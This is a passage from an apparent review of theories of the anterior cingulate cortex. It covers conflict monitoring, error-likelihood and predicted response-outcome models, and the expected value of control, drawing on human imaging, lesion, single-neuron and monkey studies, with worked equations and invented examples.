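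Researchers can make repetitions rare by using more stimuli and then exclude those that remain. Ullsperger, Bylsma and Botvinick did this in 2005 and still found conflict adaptation. However, with a larger set of stimuli, the word can predict the correct response, even though participants are supposed to ignore it. For example, if there are four colours and half of the trials are congruent, the word RED appears in red ink on 50 per cent of its trials and in each of the other three colours on about 17 per cent.

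People learn such associations, which psychologists call contingencies, and respond faster when the stimulus fits them. In a block where most trials are congruent, the word predicts the response even better, so congruent trials become faster and interference grows, whether or not people adjust their attention. People also rely less on a learned association after a trial that broke it. Incongruent trials break the association between a word and its own colour, so this could also reduce interference on the next trial.

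The problem is clearest when words in the same block differ in how often they are congruent. If RED is usually congruent and BLUE usually incongruent, interference is smaller for BLUE. A general increase in control can't explain this, because participants don't know which word will come next. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) revised the conflict model so that control applied separately to each item, and their version reproduced the effect. Learned contingencies explain it without any control, because each word predicts a different response.

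To test for conflict adaptation without either problem, researchers can divide the stimuli into two sets and alternate between them. For example, the words RED and GREEN each appear equally often in red and green ink on odd trials, and BLUE and YELLOW each appear equally often in blue and yellow ink on even trials. With this design, no word or colour repeats from one trial to the next, no word predicts the response, and half of the trials are still congruent.

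Experiments that control for both problems have had mixed results. Schmidt and De Houwer found no conflict adaptation in 2011, but several later studies did. In 2014, Weissman, Jiang and Egner found that conflict adaptation was more reliable when the distracting information came before the target, presumably because people had more time to suppress it. The original explanation therefore can't be dismissed, but the effect is more limited than the early studies suggested.

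Even the effect that remains might have another cause. People may learn when to respond as well as which response to make, so a series of fast responses prepares them to respond quickly again. This helps on easy trials, but on a hard trial the right response isn't ready in time. Schmidt and Weissman (2016) looked for signs of such learning in two experiments that had removed repetitions and contingencies. Interference was smaller after slower responses, but only if the previous trial had been congruent. A learned rhythm could produce this, but so could conflict if, as Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick had argued, some congruent trials are slow because wrong responses become active. Researchers also disagree about whether learned rhythms explain the effect of frequent incongruent trials, partly because the result depends on how they transform the response times before analysis.

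### Two responses that do not compete

On an incongruent trial, two responses become active and they are incompatible. Ordinary conflict tasks can't separate the effects of these two facts. Brown did so in 2009 by changing the flanker task so that, in some conditions, participants pressed both keys at once if the middle letter called for one key and the outer letters for the other. The responses no longer competed, so the conflict account gives no reason to expect extra activity in the anterior cingulate.

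Brown still found a small but significant increase in medial frontal activity when the stimulus called for two responses instead of one. Part of the usual difference between incongruent and congruent trials may therefore reflect the number of active responses rather than competition between them. But activity was higher still when the responses conflicted, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of conflict.

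This second influence would follow if the region contains neurons for particular actions. In an invented example, 100 neurons respond to the left key and 100 to the right. On a congruent trial, each left neuron fires 20 times a second and each right neuron 5 times, for a total of 2,500 spikes a second. On an incongruent trial, each right neuron fires 15 times a second and the total rises to 3,500. A scanner would register more activity, although each neuron's firing reflects only how active its own response is. Nakamura and others proposed an explanation like this in 2005, after recording from monkeys and finding no neurons that responded to conflict. Heilbronner and Hayden compare such a signal to the heat of a car engine, which is a by-product of combustion and does not regulate how the car drives.

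### Recordings from single neurons

If the ACC monitors conflict explicitly, some of its neurons should fire more when incompatible responses are active, regardless of which responses they are. Monkeys offer the best opportunity to look for such neurons, and most searches have failed. Heilbronner and Hayden list five further studies that tested for conflict signals in the dorsal ACC and found none. A few newer studies found modest effects but did not identify a distinct population of conflict neurons or explain why the earlier searches had failed.

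Defenders of the theory have questioned the comparison between species. In 2009, Cole, Yeung and others pointed to anatomical differences between the human and monkey cingulate, which might mean the recordings came from areas with different functions. Monkeys also practise for months before researchers record from them, and in people, practice can reduce ACC activity. But monkeys slow down on conflict trials and adjust afterwards, so their brains presumably register the difficulty somewhere.

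In 2012, Sheth and others reported on patients with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who were undergoing a cingulotomy, in which surgeons destroy a small part of the dorsal ACC. The researchers scanned the patients before the operation, recorded from neurons during it and tested behaviour again afterwards. Patients saw three numbers and reported which one differed from the other two. The researchers could make this harder by placing that number in a misleading position or by using distractors that were themselves possible answers.

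Individual neurons fired more on harder trials, which fits conflict monitoring. But they also fired more when the previous trial had been hard, which is the opposite of what the 1999 imaging study found.

Sheth and others interpreted the firing as a prediction of how demanding the next trial will be, which starts high after a hard trial because the brain expects another. In Botvinick's model, conflict falls on a second incongruent trial because control has risen. Neurons that measured conflict would then fire less on the second trial, while neurons that carried either the level of control or the expected demand would fire more. On this reading, the cells in the patients' ACC were closer to the regulative part of the model than to its conflict detector.

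The mismatch has other possible explanations. Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, note that the fMRI signal may reflect input from other regions instead of firing by local neurons. Input to the ACC could fall after a conflict trial while firing within the ACC rises. The surgeons were also able to record from only a small sample of cells, in people whose disorder involves the same brain circuits. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

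A larger study of people with epilepsy makes the idea of a prediction more plausible. In 2022, Fu, Rutishauser and others reported on neurons in the dorsal ACC and the pre-supplementary motor area while participants did the Stroop task and a number task like the one Sheth's patients did. Some neurons signalled conflict, some errors, and some the probability of conflict. Neurons that signalled conflict after a response appeared to help update the estimate of that probability. A neuron that carried such an estimate would fire more after a conflict trial, as the neurons Sheth recorded did.

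The same study addressed a question that Botvinick and colleagues had left open in 2001, whether the brain has one conflict signal or many. Some neurons responded to conflict in only one of the tasks and others in both, and the two kinds were mixed together. The pattern of firing across the whole population had one component common to both tasks and another specific to each. A region that received these signals could therefore detect both that conflict had occurred and which kind it was.

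### People with damage to the cingulate

In 2005, Fellows and Farah tested the theory's predictions about brain damage in four patients with dorsal ACC lesions. The patients slowed down normally after errors and adjusted normally when the experimenters changed the amount of conflict in a Stroop task and in a task that required them to withhold some responses. In another group of 21 people with ACC lesions, 15 performed within normal limits on every aspect of the Stroop task. Only patients whose damage was higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobes showed exaggerated interference. This fits the imaging evidence that the pre-supplementary motor area responds to conflict more consistently than the cingulate.

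Experiments on monkeys also count against the theory. Damage to the cortex in the cingulate sulcus did not stop the animals from adjusting after conflict, but it made them worse at using their history of rewards to choose between actions.

Other patients do lose conflict adaptation. In 2007, di Pellegrino, Ciaramelli and Làdavas gave the Simon task to people with damage to the rostral ACC, the part nearer the front of the brain. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere showed less interference after an incongruent trial, but the patients with rostral damage did not. Sheth's patients lost the effect after surgery on the dorsal ACC. Their results are especially informative because the researchers could compare the same patients before and after the damage.

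Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, found that people can lose the ability to adjust after an error and still be aware of making it. They tested seven men with damage to the rostral ACC and neighbouring cortex, seven with damage outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men. Each completed 512 flanker trials and said after every response whether it was correct. The fast error signal, measured as the difference between the voltage just after an error and the voltage just after a correct response, was much smaller in the men with rostral damage. These men reported their errors as well as the other groups did but, unlike those groups, were not more accurate on the trial after an error. This suggests that the fast signal contributes to adjustment and that people can become aware of an error by another route. Modirrousta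 and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, had also found that patients whose damage included the dorsal ACC remained aware of their errors.

Differences between the patients may explain some of the disagreement. Six of the seven men in Maier's study had damage on both sides of the brain. Several patients in other studies had damage on one side, and Maier and colleagues cite two people with dorsal ACC damage on one side whose ERN was entirely intact. The undamaged side may have been enough to produce it. Location matters too, since rostral damage might deprive the dorsal ACC of information about why an error is bad without destroying the area that generates the ERN. With four patients in one study and seven in another, researchers can't easily separate these possibilities.

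Still, the patients have fewer difficulties than one would expect from the imaging studies. Vassena and colleagues report that this is partly why Holroyd and Yeung proposed a different role for the ACC. On their account, it selects long courses of action and keeps people motivated to complete them, rather than adjusting behaviour after each conflict or error. Yeung had helped develop the conflict explanation of the ERN.

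### Three separate claims

The original theory claimed that the brain represents conflict, that the ACC computes it, and that the ACC's signal causes adjustments in control. Separating these three claims makes the disagreement easier to follow.

There is good evidence that the anterior cingulate carries information about conflict in people. The neurons that Fu, Rutishauser and others recorded did so in more than one task, so conflict is more than a label experimenters attach to slow trials. The monkey recordings don't settle how common such neurons are, and much of the activity seen in scanners could still come from cells that represent actions or expectations.

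The second claim requires more than finding the signal in the ACC, because the region might receive it from elsewhere. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* describes recordings from people with epilepsy during a Stroop task. Differences between congruent and incongruent trials appeared earlier in the ACC than in the other frontal areas, as one would expect if the ACC detects conflict and then sends a signal to the rest. But only 34 of the 469 electrodes were in the ACC, and the signals were also related to response time. The order seems to differ for errors, where the signal peaks first in the pre-supplementary motor area. A firmer test would be to switch off the ACC temporarily and see whether conflict signals disappear from the other areas.

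Sheth's surgical patients provide the most direct evidence for the third claim, because they lost conflict adaptation when they lost part of the ACC. But Fellows and Farah's patients show that at least some people can adjust without an intact dorsal ACC. Even the surgical result doesn't establish that the lost signal measured conflict, because removing a region that predicts demand or sets the level of control would abolish the same adjustment.

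## Does the anterior cingulate predict errors instead?

Some findings that are hard to explain with conflict monitoring theory make more sense if ACC activity depends on predictions. Examples include the neurons in Sheth's surgical patients that fired more after a hard trial and the ERN-like signal that follows negative feedback. Between 2002 and 2011, researchers developed several theories in which the ACC responds to what a person has learned to expect.

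### A learning signal from dopamine

Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that the ERN reflects a signal the brain uses for learning. They drew on recordings by Schultz and others from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In a typical task, a monkey presses a lever when a green light comes on and then receives a reward. At first the neurons fire in a burst when the reward arrives. Once the monkey has learned the task, they fire when the light comes on and no longer respond to the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, their firing drops at the moment it was due.

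This pattern resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems can learn from rewards. The quantity is called the temporal difference error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward received, *V* is the prediction of future reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a monkey's *V* is 0.9 just before a possible reward of 1, and it expects nothing after that. Then δ is 0.1 if the reward comes and −0.9 if it doesn't. Learning moves the prediction in the direction of δ, so the error shrinks as the predictions improve.

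On Holroyd and Coles's account, dopamine normally inhibits neurons in the ACC. When an outcome is worse than expected, dopamine neurons fire less, so those neurons become more active, and this activity appears at the scalp as the ERN. The ACC uses the dopamine signal to learn which of several motor systems should control behaviour in the current task.

The theory readily explains the response to negative feedback. In an experiment that Miltner, Braun and Coles published in 1997, people pressed a button when they thought one second had passed and then learned whether they had been close enough. Negative feedback evoked an ERN whether people saw, heard or felt it. The feedback came some time after the button press, so the process that produced the mistake can't have caused the signal.

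The theory also implies that the signal should move from the feedback to the response as people learn. At first they discover a mistake only from the feedback, but once they know which key is correct, they can recognise a mistake from the key press itself. Using fMRI, Mars et al. (2005) found this shift in ACC activity.

The role of dopamine is less certain. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, a later review, describes the evidence for it as mixed and reports that researchers have reinterpreted the feedback signal as a positive voltage change in response to rewards. If they are right, the ERN and the feedback signal may not come from the same system, and the feedback experiments support the theory less than they first seemed to.

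Another difficulty is that a small wave resembling the ERN appears after correct responses, when nothing has gone worse than expected. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* explains that this contradicts the theory only if the wave is a small ERN and not a separate signal. Alexander and Brown (2010) raise a more basic problem in *Computational models of performance monitoring and cognitive control*. If dopamine neurons teach the ACC to monitor performance, something must first have taught those neurons to recognise an error.

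### From past errors to early warnings

In Brown and Braver's (2005) model, an error signal of this kind trains simulated ACC cells to predict mistakes. Each error strengthens the connections between the stimuli that preceded it and these cells. When similar stimuli appear again, more of the cells become active, even if no responses compete and no mistake follows. Their activity reflects error likelihood, the learned probability of a mistake in that context. People make more mistakes on incongruent trials, so the ACC's response to those trials might reflect the risk of error instead of conflict.

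Brown and Braver needed trials that differed in error likelihood but not in conflict. They used a change-signal task, which Gunzelmann and Moore (2012) describe in detail in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Neuropsychological Function and Cognitive Performance*. The participant sees an arrow and presses the left or right key to match it. On a third of trials, a second arrow soon appears, pointing the other way, and the participant has to abandon the first response and make the opposite one. This is harder when the second arrow comes later.

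The arrows came in two colours. Brown and Braver intended people to fail on 50 per cent of the change trials in the hard colour and 4 per cent in the easy one, but did not tell them. To produce these error rates, the computer adjusted the delay before the second arrow. The delay began at 250 milliseconds and shortened by 50 milliseconds after each error. After each correct change response, it lengthened by 50 milliseconds for the hard colour and 2 milliseconds for the easy one. The delay settles when the lengthening and shortening balance. If *e* is the error rate, this happens for the hard colour when 50*e* = 50(1 − *e*), so *e* is 0.5, and for the easy colour when 50*e* = 2(1 − *e*), so *e* is about 0.04.

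Participants completed an average of 535 trials during fMRI. The ACC was more active on change trials than on single-arrow trials, and among change trials it was more active for the hard colour than the easy one. Conflict could explain both results. The critical comparison was between single-arrow trials, which differed only in colour. The ACC was more active for the colour in which people had made more errors, as the error-likelihood model had predicted.

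Gunzelmann and Moore repeated the task with 33 people outside a scanner. On change trials, people took longer to respond when the delay was longer, so time on task could account for the extra ACC activity that Brown and Braver had found there. On single-arrow trials, response times for the two colours were statistically indistinguishable, which makes time on task a poor explanation for the critical result. But Brown and Braver had described the ACC as an early warning system that recruits control. Gunzelmann and Moore found no sign that the warning changed what people did, and only nine of their participants could say what the colours meant.

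### Failed tests and replies

In *Error likelihood prediction in the medial frontal cortex*, Nieuwenhuis, Schweizer and colleagues (2007), including Botvinick, tested whether medial frontal activity increases after a cue that signals a high error rate. They ran three experiments, two with fMRI and one with scalp electrodes. All three showed the usual increase in activity with errors, conflict and negative feedback, so the methods could detect familiar effects. None showed an increase after the high-error cues, or any sign that one developed as people learned. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis needed more evidence "to remain tenable".

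*Dissociating response conflict and error likelihood in anterior cingulate cortex* (Yeung and Nieuwenhuis, 2009) tested the two theories against each other. In its simulations, fast responses were often wrong even though they involved little conflict. Slow responses involved more conflict and were usually right. A fast response occurs when one option reaches the threshold before the other has become very active. This keeps conflict low, but it also leaves little time to process the stimulus, so errors are more likely. Yeung and Nieuwenhuis then recorded the N2, a voltage change that occurs before the response and that conflict theorists attribute to the ACC. The N2 was larger when conflict was high and smaller when errors were likely.

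This result is strong evidence against the idea that the N2 measures the chance of an error on the current trial. It is weaker evidence against Brown and Braver's hypothesis, which concerns what people have learned from cues. Participants can't learn from a cue how quickly they are about to respond, so the learned error likelihood may have been the same on fast and slow trials. If so, however, it can't explain why the N2 differed between those trials.

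Brown and Braver replied to the failed tests by extending their theory from the likelihood of an error to its expected loss, which is the likelihood multiplied by the size of the consequences. A 50 per cent chance of losing £2 and a 5 per cent chance of losing £20 both have an expected loss of £1. If an error has no consequences, a cue that predicts it may produce little response. Alexander and Brown report that further studies replicated the original effect and suggested why some people don't show it. The effect may be strongest in people who avoid risk and nearly absent in those who seek it.

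Differences in attitudes to risk could explain some failures to find the effect, but they would have to explain three consecutive failures by Nieuwenhuis's group. This explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers measure these attitudes independently and predict in advance who will show the effect.

The model also makes a more distinctive prediction, that people with a large error-likelihood effect should have a small conflict effect. Before learning, an incongruent stimulus activates many of the simulated cells. As the model learns which stimuli precede errors, the activity becomes more selective and the response to incongruent trials shrinks. Brown and Braver found this inverse relationship with fMRI in 2008. The same process might explain why the ACC's response to Stroop trials faded during a session even though behavioural interference did not.

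Another reply, from *Proactive and Reactive Processes in the Medial Frontal Cortex*, is that the experiments that found no effect used cues that didn't help people perform better. In that paper's experiment, people saw a preview that showed how much effort a maze would need. The preview of a demanding maze evoked a medial frontal signal that peaked after about 480 milliseconds. But a demanding maze also calls for more effort, so the signal could reflect preparation for that effort as easily as the risk of error.

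### Patients who correct their errors slowly

If the ACC predicts errors, people with damage there should be worse at anticipating them. Modirrousta and Fellows tested five patients whose strokes had damaged the dorsal ACC and nearby cortex, along with 19 healthy people. Each did several versions of a flanker task with arrows. The researchers gave the patients more time so that both groups made errors at similar rates.

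In the first version, the patients slowed by an average of 54 milliseconds after errors and the healthy group by 24, a difference that was not statistically significant. This agrees with Fellows and Farah's evidence against conflict monitoring theory, although three of the five patients had also taken part in their study.

In another version, people pressed a separate key whenever they thought they had made an error. The patients reported 43 per cent of their errors and the healthy group 64 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant either, but one patient couldn't do the task, and a comparison with only four patients could easily have missed a real impairment.

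The groups differed most clearly when people had to correct their errors immediately by pressing the other key. The patients corrected 66 per cent of their errors and the healthy group 68 per cent, but the patients took 709 milliseconds on average, compared with 223 for the healthy group. All five patients were slow, and the delay was out of proportion to their general slowness. They had no special difficulty doing two things at once, since both groups reported 81 per cent of the brief blinks of a frame around the arrows.

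Modirrousta and Fellows concluded that the patients had lost a fast way of anticipating errors but could still recognise them by a slower process. The researchers used a memory task to test whether people are conscious of this anticipation. Participants saw a series of letters and responded when one matched the letter two places earlier, pressing one key if they were certain and another if only somewhat certain.

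The patients pressed a key for a letter that didn't match 16.4 times on average, compared with 0.9 times in the healthy group. They were also less able to tell when they might be wrong:

| Group | "Somewhat certain" on errors | "Somewhat certain" on correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 70% | 15% |
| Patients | 14% | 17% |

If "somewhat certain" counts as an alarm, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.78 for the healthy people and 0.49 for the patients, which is no better than chance. However, the comparison of errors includes only the three patients and four healthy people who made at least two errors. The same five patients had also done poorly at predicting their own memory performance in a separate study.

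This supports the idea that the region helps people judge their current response more than the idea that it learns error rates from cues, because people reported their confidence as they responded and the tasks had no cue like Brown and Braver's colours. The slow corrections have another possible explanation. Hochman, Vaidya and Fellows (2014), in *Evidence for a Role for the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found that when the wrong response involved two fingers instead of one, the ERN was larger and people corrected fewer of their errors. They argued that the dorsal ACC helps people disengage from a wrong action and make the right one. Patients who had trouble disengaging would correct errors slowly even if they anticipated them normally, but this would not explain the misplaced confidence in the memory task.

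### Predicting good and bad outcomes

The error-likelihood model learned to predict only errors. *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor* (Alexander and Brown, 2011) extended it to good outcomes. The resulting predicted response-outcome (PRO) model keeps a separate prediction for each possible result of an action. For the change-signal task it keeps four, because people can make the original response or the changed one, and each can be right or wrong. Holroyd and Coles's model instead combined all outcomes into a single prediction of reward.

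Alexander and Brown call the model's signal for missing outcomes negative surprise:

ωᴺ = Σᵢ max(*V*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ, 0)

*V*ᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome *i*, and *O*ᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. The model subtracts *O*ᵢ from *V*ᵢ for each outcome, drops any differences below zero and adds up the rest. The "negative" in "negative surprise" means that a predicted outcome did not occur, whether that outcome was good or bad.

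Suppose the only possible outcomes are success and error, and the model predicts success with probability 0.95 and error with probability 0.05. After an error, negative surprise is 0.95, all of it from the success that didn't occur. After a success, negative surprise is 0.05, all of it from the error that didn't occur. The table gives the results for other predictions.

| Predicted probability of success | Negative surprise after an error | Negative surprise after a success |
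|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These figures fit Holroyd and Coles's experiment with common and rare letters, in which the ERN was large after rare errors and small after frequent ones. At that experiment's error rates, the model gives a negative surprise of at least 0.95 for a rare error and about 0.30 for a frequent one.

The last row of the table contains a more unusual prediction, that the ACC should respond more to successes than to errors when errors are more common. In most experiments errors are rare, so they are both unwanted and unexpected. Alexander and Brown simulated a flanker task with an error rate of 70 per cent and found the predicted reversal. They also cite experiments with people that agree with it, including a gambling task where losses outnumbered wins and the medial frontal cortex responded more strongly to wins.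 This is hard to explain if the region simply detects errors, and conflict monitoring theory gives no obvious reason for it.

### How the model explains conflict

The PRO model also predicts when an outcome will occur, and each prediction rises as that moment approaches. Until the outcome arrives, *O* is zero, so the formula gives the prediction. If the outcome occurs on time, it cancels the prediction and the signal falls; otherwise, the signal peaks and slowly fades. The same quantity is therefore a prediction before the outcome and a measure of surprise afterwards.

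The model attributes greater activity on incongruent trials to a larger number of predicted responses. In an invented example, the first arrow in the change-signal task produces a prediction of 0.6 that the person will press the left key, and a second arrow adds a prediction of 0.5 for the right key. The model doesn't allow a cue to have a negative prediction, so the second arrow can't cancel the first, and the total rises from 0.6 to 1.1. Activity increases whether or not the responses are compatible, which fits Brown's finding of extra activity when people had to press both keys. *A computational model of risk, conflict, and individual difference effects* (2008) had already suggested that apparent conflict effects combine a higher likelihood of error with a larger number of cued responses.

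Alexander and Brown explain the N2 results by timing. On a slow trial, the expected correct response takes longer to arrive, so the prediction goes unmet for longer and the signal grows. Slow responses are also more accurate, so the simulated signal was larger when errors were less likely, as Yeung and Nieuwenhuis had found in people. But the PRO model and the time-on-task account both predict more activity on slower trials, so these results can't easily distinguish them. A better test would be to delay feedback that people already expect. In the simulation, an extra delay of 400 milliseconds on a fifth of trials increased the signal, even though the feedback itself was expected.

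The model may also explain why researchers have found so few conflict neurons in monkeys. Its individual units predict particular outcomes, and conflict appears only in their combined activity. Alexander and Brown compared these units with neurons whose firing rises before an expected reward, stops if the reward comes and continues if it does not. The two matched well, but the neurons were in the supplementary eye field, not the ACC.

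Alexander and Brown set the model's seven adjustable values using people's response times and error rates in the change-signal task. The model then made errors on 52 per cent of trials in the hard condition and 5.2 per cent in the easy one. They did not fit it to recordings of brain activity, so its agreement with those recordings is more impressive than if they had. However, they changed some settings for the flanker task, and they describe the predictions about brain activity as qualitative, meaning that the model predicts which condition should produce more activity but not how much more.

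### Surprise and value

Alexander and Brown (2017), in *The Role of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Prediction Error*, stress that surprise is neither good nor bad in itself. They borrow an example from the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, in which a man who has seen only short-tailed sheep is surprised by the long-tailed sheep of Morocco. His surprise reflects a mistaken expectation rather than a defect in the sheep.

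The PRO formula has the same property. It gives a negative surprise of 0.9 both for a student who expects to pass an exam with a probability of 0.9 and fails, and for one who expects to fail with a probability of 0.9 and passes. Both should revise their expectations, but only the first has a reason to study differently. The formula also gives a weak signal for a familiar failure. If someone knows they succeed only 5 per cent of the time, each new error produces a negative surprise of just 0.05. The prediction of an error could still serve as a warning before the action.

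In Alexander and Brown's 2011 model, the greater the surprise, the more slowly the model revises its predictions of what an action will lead to. They reasoned that a rare event in a stable task is probably noise. When the task keeps changing, predictions are weaker and surprises are smaller but more frequent, so the model learns faster.

*A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* extends the theory beyond actions, because the region also responds to pain and to new stimuli when people don't have to act. The extension covers more findings but makes the theory less specific. Researchers have used prediction errors to explain activity in many parts of the brain, including the visual and auditory cortex, so a surprise signal in the ACC would not show what is special about it.

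The PRO model needs information beyond its surprise signal to decide how to act. It learns to suppress a response when it predicts that the response will turn out badly, using a separate number that represents how good or bad each outcome was. The number is 1 for an error, which strengthens the suppression, and −0.1 for a correct response, which weakens it slightly. Alexander and Brown chose these two values rather than having the model learn them.

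## Does the anterior cingulate work out whether control is worth its cost?

A conflict or surprise signal can show that something is wrong, but not whether it is worth correcting. A student who finds a practice question confusing might concentrate harder, skip it or stop for the night. The best choice depends on how much a correct answer is worth and how much effort it would take. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the dorsal ACC makes this kind of calculation. Botvinick and Cohen had helped develop conflict monitoring theory, and the new theory kept conflict, but only as one of several things the ACC takes into account.

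### Choosing a control signal

Shenhav and colleagues divide control into monitoring, which detects a problem, specification, which chooses a response and produces a control signal, and regulation, which carries out that signal. In their theory, the dorsal ACC monitors and specifies, while the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, does most of the regulating. Other regions, such as the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex, supply the ACC with information about how good or bad events are.

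A control signal has an identity, which is the process it acts on, and an intensity, which is how strongly it acts. In the Stroop network, the identity is represented by which task unit is active, and the intensity by how active that unit is. Conflict changed only the intensity in the 2001 simulations. In the new theory, the ACC chooses both. The same calculation could therefore lead a person to concentrate harder on the ink colour or to abandon the task for a better one.

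Some evidence for this division of labour comes from a 2007 study by Johnston and others, in which monkeys switched between looking towards a target and looking away from it. Just after a switch, neurons in the dorsal ACC distinguished the two rules earlier and more strongly than neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. After more trials with the same rule, the pattern reversed. One would expect this if the ACC selects a rule and the prefrontal cortex maintains it.

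Dosenbach and others have argued that the ACC also regulates, because in their scans it stayed active throughout a task. Shenhav and colleagues reply that the ACC might be continually re-evaluating how much control the task needs. Sustained activity fits both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

### The equations

The theory defines the expected value of control (EVC) as the payoff a person can expect from a control signal, minus the cost of applying it:

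EVC(signal, state) = [Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ)] − Cost(signal)

Here the signal has a particular identity and intensity. The state includes both the surroundings, such as how hard the task is, and the person's own condition, such as how motivated they are. Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) is the probability of outcome *i*, such as a correct answer or an error, if the person applies that signal in that state. The sum adds up the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. The cost rises with the intensity of the signal.

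The value of an outcome includes what the person can gain afterwards:

Value(outcome) = ImmediateReward(outcome) + γ × maxⱼ EVC(signalⱼ, outcome)

The immediate reward is negative for outcomes such as pain or lost money. Each outcome is also the state in which the person makes the next choice, so the last term is the EVC of the best signal available there. γ discounts later rewards, as in the temporal difference error.

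The ACC then chooses the best signal, which Shenhav and colleagues call signal*:

signal* = arg maxᵢ EVC(signalᵢ, state)

"Arg max" means the signal that gives the highest value. The regulating regions maintain this signal until monitoring detects a change that makes a different signal better.

### A Stroop example

Suppose a participant has to name the ink colour when the word RED appears in green, and can apply weak, medium or strong control. Stronger control makes a correct answer more likely but costs more. Only correct answers earn points. The next trial is the same whichever level the participant chooses, so future rewards don't affect the choice. All the numbers are invented.

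| Control | Accuracy | Cost | EVC if reward is 4 | EVC if reward is 10 | EVC if reward is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 0.5 | **2.3** | 6.5 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 90% | 1.5 | 2.1 | **7.5** | 43.5 |
| Strong | 96% | 4.0 | −0.2 | 5.6 | **44.0** |

For a reward of 10 points, medium control has the highest EVC, at 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5. Strong control would prevent more errors, but the extra accuracy is worth only 0.6 points and costs another 2.5. Weak control is best for rewards below 5 points, medium control for rewards between 5 and about 42, and strong control for larger rewards. Reading the word would cost almost nothing but give the wrong answer.

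Future rewards matter when an error has lasting consequences. Suppose each correct answer earns 10 points, γ is 0.9, and the session continues until the first error. A correct answer would then be worth about 47 points, because it would also keep the session going, and strong control would be best. Rats seem to take future rewards into account in a similar way. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports that they passed up a fast, random strategy that would have earned more at first, and instead responded in a way that helped them learn the task faster and earned them more in total.

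The effect of difficulty depends on how much accuracy improves with control. If the three accuracies in the table fell to 40, 60 and 90 per cent, strong control would become the best choice for 10 points. If the ink were almost invisible and the accuracies were 30, 32 and 35 per cent, weak control would be best, because stronger control would barely improve accuracy. The theory therefore can't predict the effect of difficulty without an assumption about how accuracy improves with control.

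Under assumptions that Shenhav and colleagues consider plausible, ACC activity should increase with both the difficulty of a task and the reward for doing it well. Kouneiher and others found both effects in 2009. When people judged letters and could earn bonuses, ACC activity was higher on harder trials and in blocks with larger bonuses. However, activity in those blocks was also higher on trials that participants knew in advance offered no bonus. The ACC may have been tracking the general stakes rather than the reward for the current trial.

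### What becomes of conflict?

In the new theory, conflict is still a sign that control may be too weak, but so are slow responses, errors, negative feedback and pain. Other information about the current state, such as an instruction, a sudden threat or a falling reward from the current task, helps determine which task to do.

In the 2001 equation, more conflict always leads to more control in a task like the Stroop, but in the EVC theory, a person can detect conflict and do nothing about it because the reward is too small. Conflict might still be a good shortcut for setting control when accuracy matters. In 2009, Yu and others calculated how strongly a person should attend to the middle letter in the flanker task, and showed that a system could come close to this ideal by adjusting attention in response to conflict during the trial.

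Conflict may also be unpleasant in itself, and so affect the value of an outcome as well as the estimate of difficulty. Amemori and Graybiel (2012) gave monkeys a choice between a small reward and a larger one that came with a puff of air to the eye. Some neurons in a part of the ACC in front of the dorsal ACC were more active when the two options were almost equally attractive. These neurons tended to resemble those that responded to the strength of the air puff. But this was conflict between the values of two options, which differs from conflict between two key presses.

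The theory assigns both monitoring and specification to the ACC, so it can account for the imaging studies in which activity followed conflict and for Sheth's recordings, in which firing looked more like the level of control. It can also account for prediction errors, since the ACC needs to learn what outcomes are worth. But few results would contradict a theory this broad, and Vassena and colleagues objected in 2017 that nobody had yet turned it into a detailed model with testable predictions.

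Studies of brain damage are still difficult for the theory to explain. Shenhav and colleagues point out that people with medial frontal damage can become apathetic, as if no task were worth the effort. They also cite Fellows and Farah's finding that patients with dorsal ACC damage were slower overall, which could mean that the patients applied less control. But the same patients adjusted normally after errors and conflict, and according to the theory, the ACC is responsible for these adjustments too.

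### Do people treat mental effort as a cost?

The cost term would be unnecessary if people were happy to concentrate as hard as they could. Kool, McGuire and others tested this with the demand selection task, which *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes. Participants judge numbers, sometimes by whether they are odd or even and sometimes by their size. Before each judgement they choose between two options, one of which makes them switch between the two rules more often. The experimenters don't mention this difference or reward either choice.

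Most people come to prefer the easier option. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found that 811 participants chose it 65 per cent of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, so people don't avoid it only because they find it too difficult. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, participants chose the easier one on 87 per cent of trials.

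Some of this preference might come from a dislike of errors. In the larger study, people were right 95 per cent of the time with the easier option and 93 per cent with the harder one. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* accounted for differences in skill and found that people were fairly indifferent between two levels of demand. But the levels were close, so the difference in effort may have been too small to matter.

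Some brain imaging evidence supports a link between the ACC and the cost of effort. McGuire and Botvinick (2010) found that people whose dorsal ACC was more active during a demanding task later avoided that task more. Magno and others (2006) let people skip difficult visual searches, and the dorsal ACC was most active on the trials they skipped. Shenhav and colleagues take both results as evidence that the region registers cost. But people who skip a search presumably apply little control to it, so this activity can't simply reflect how strong a control signal they choose.

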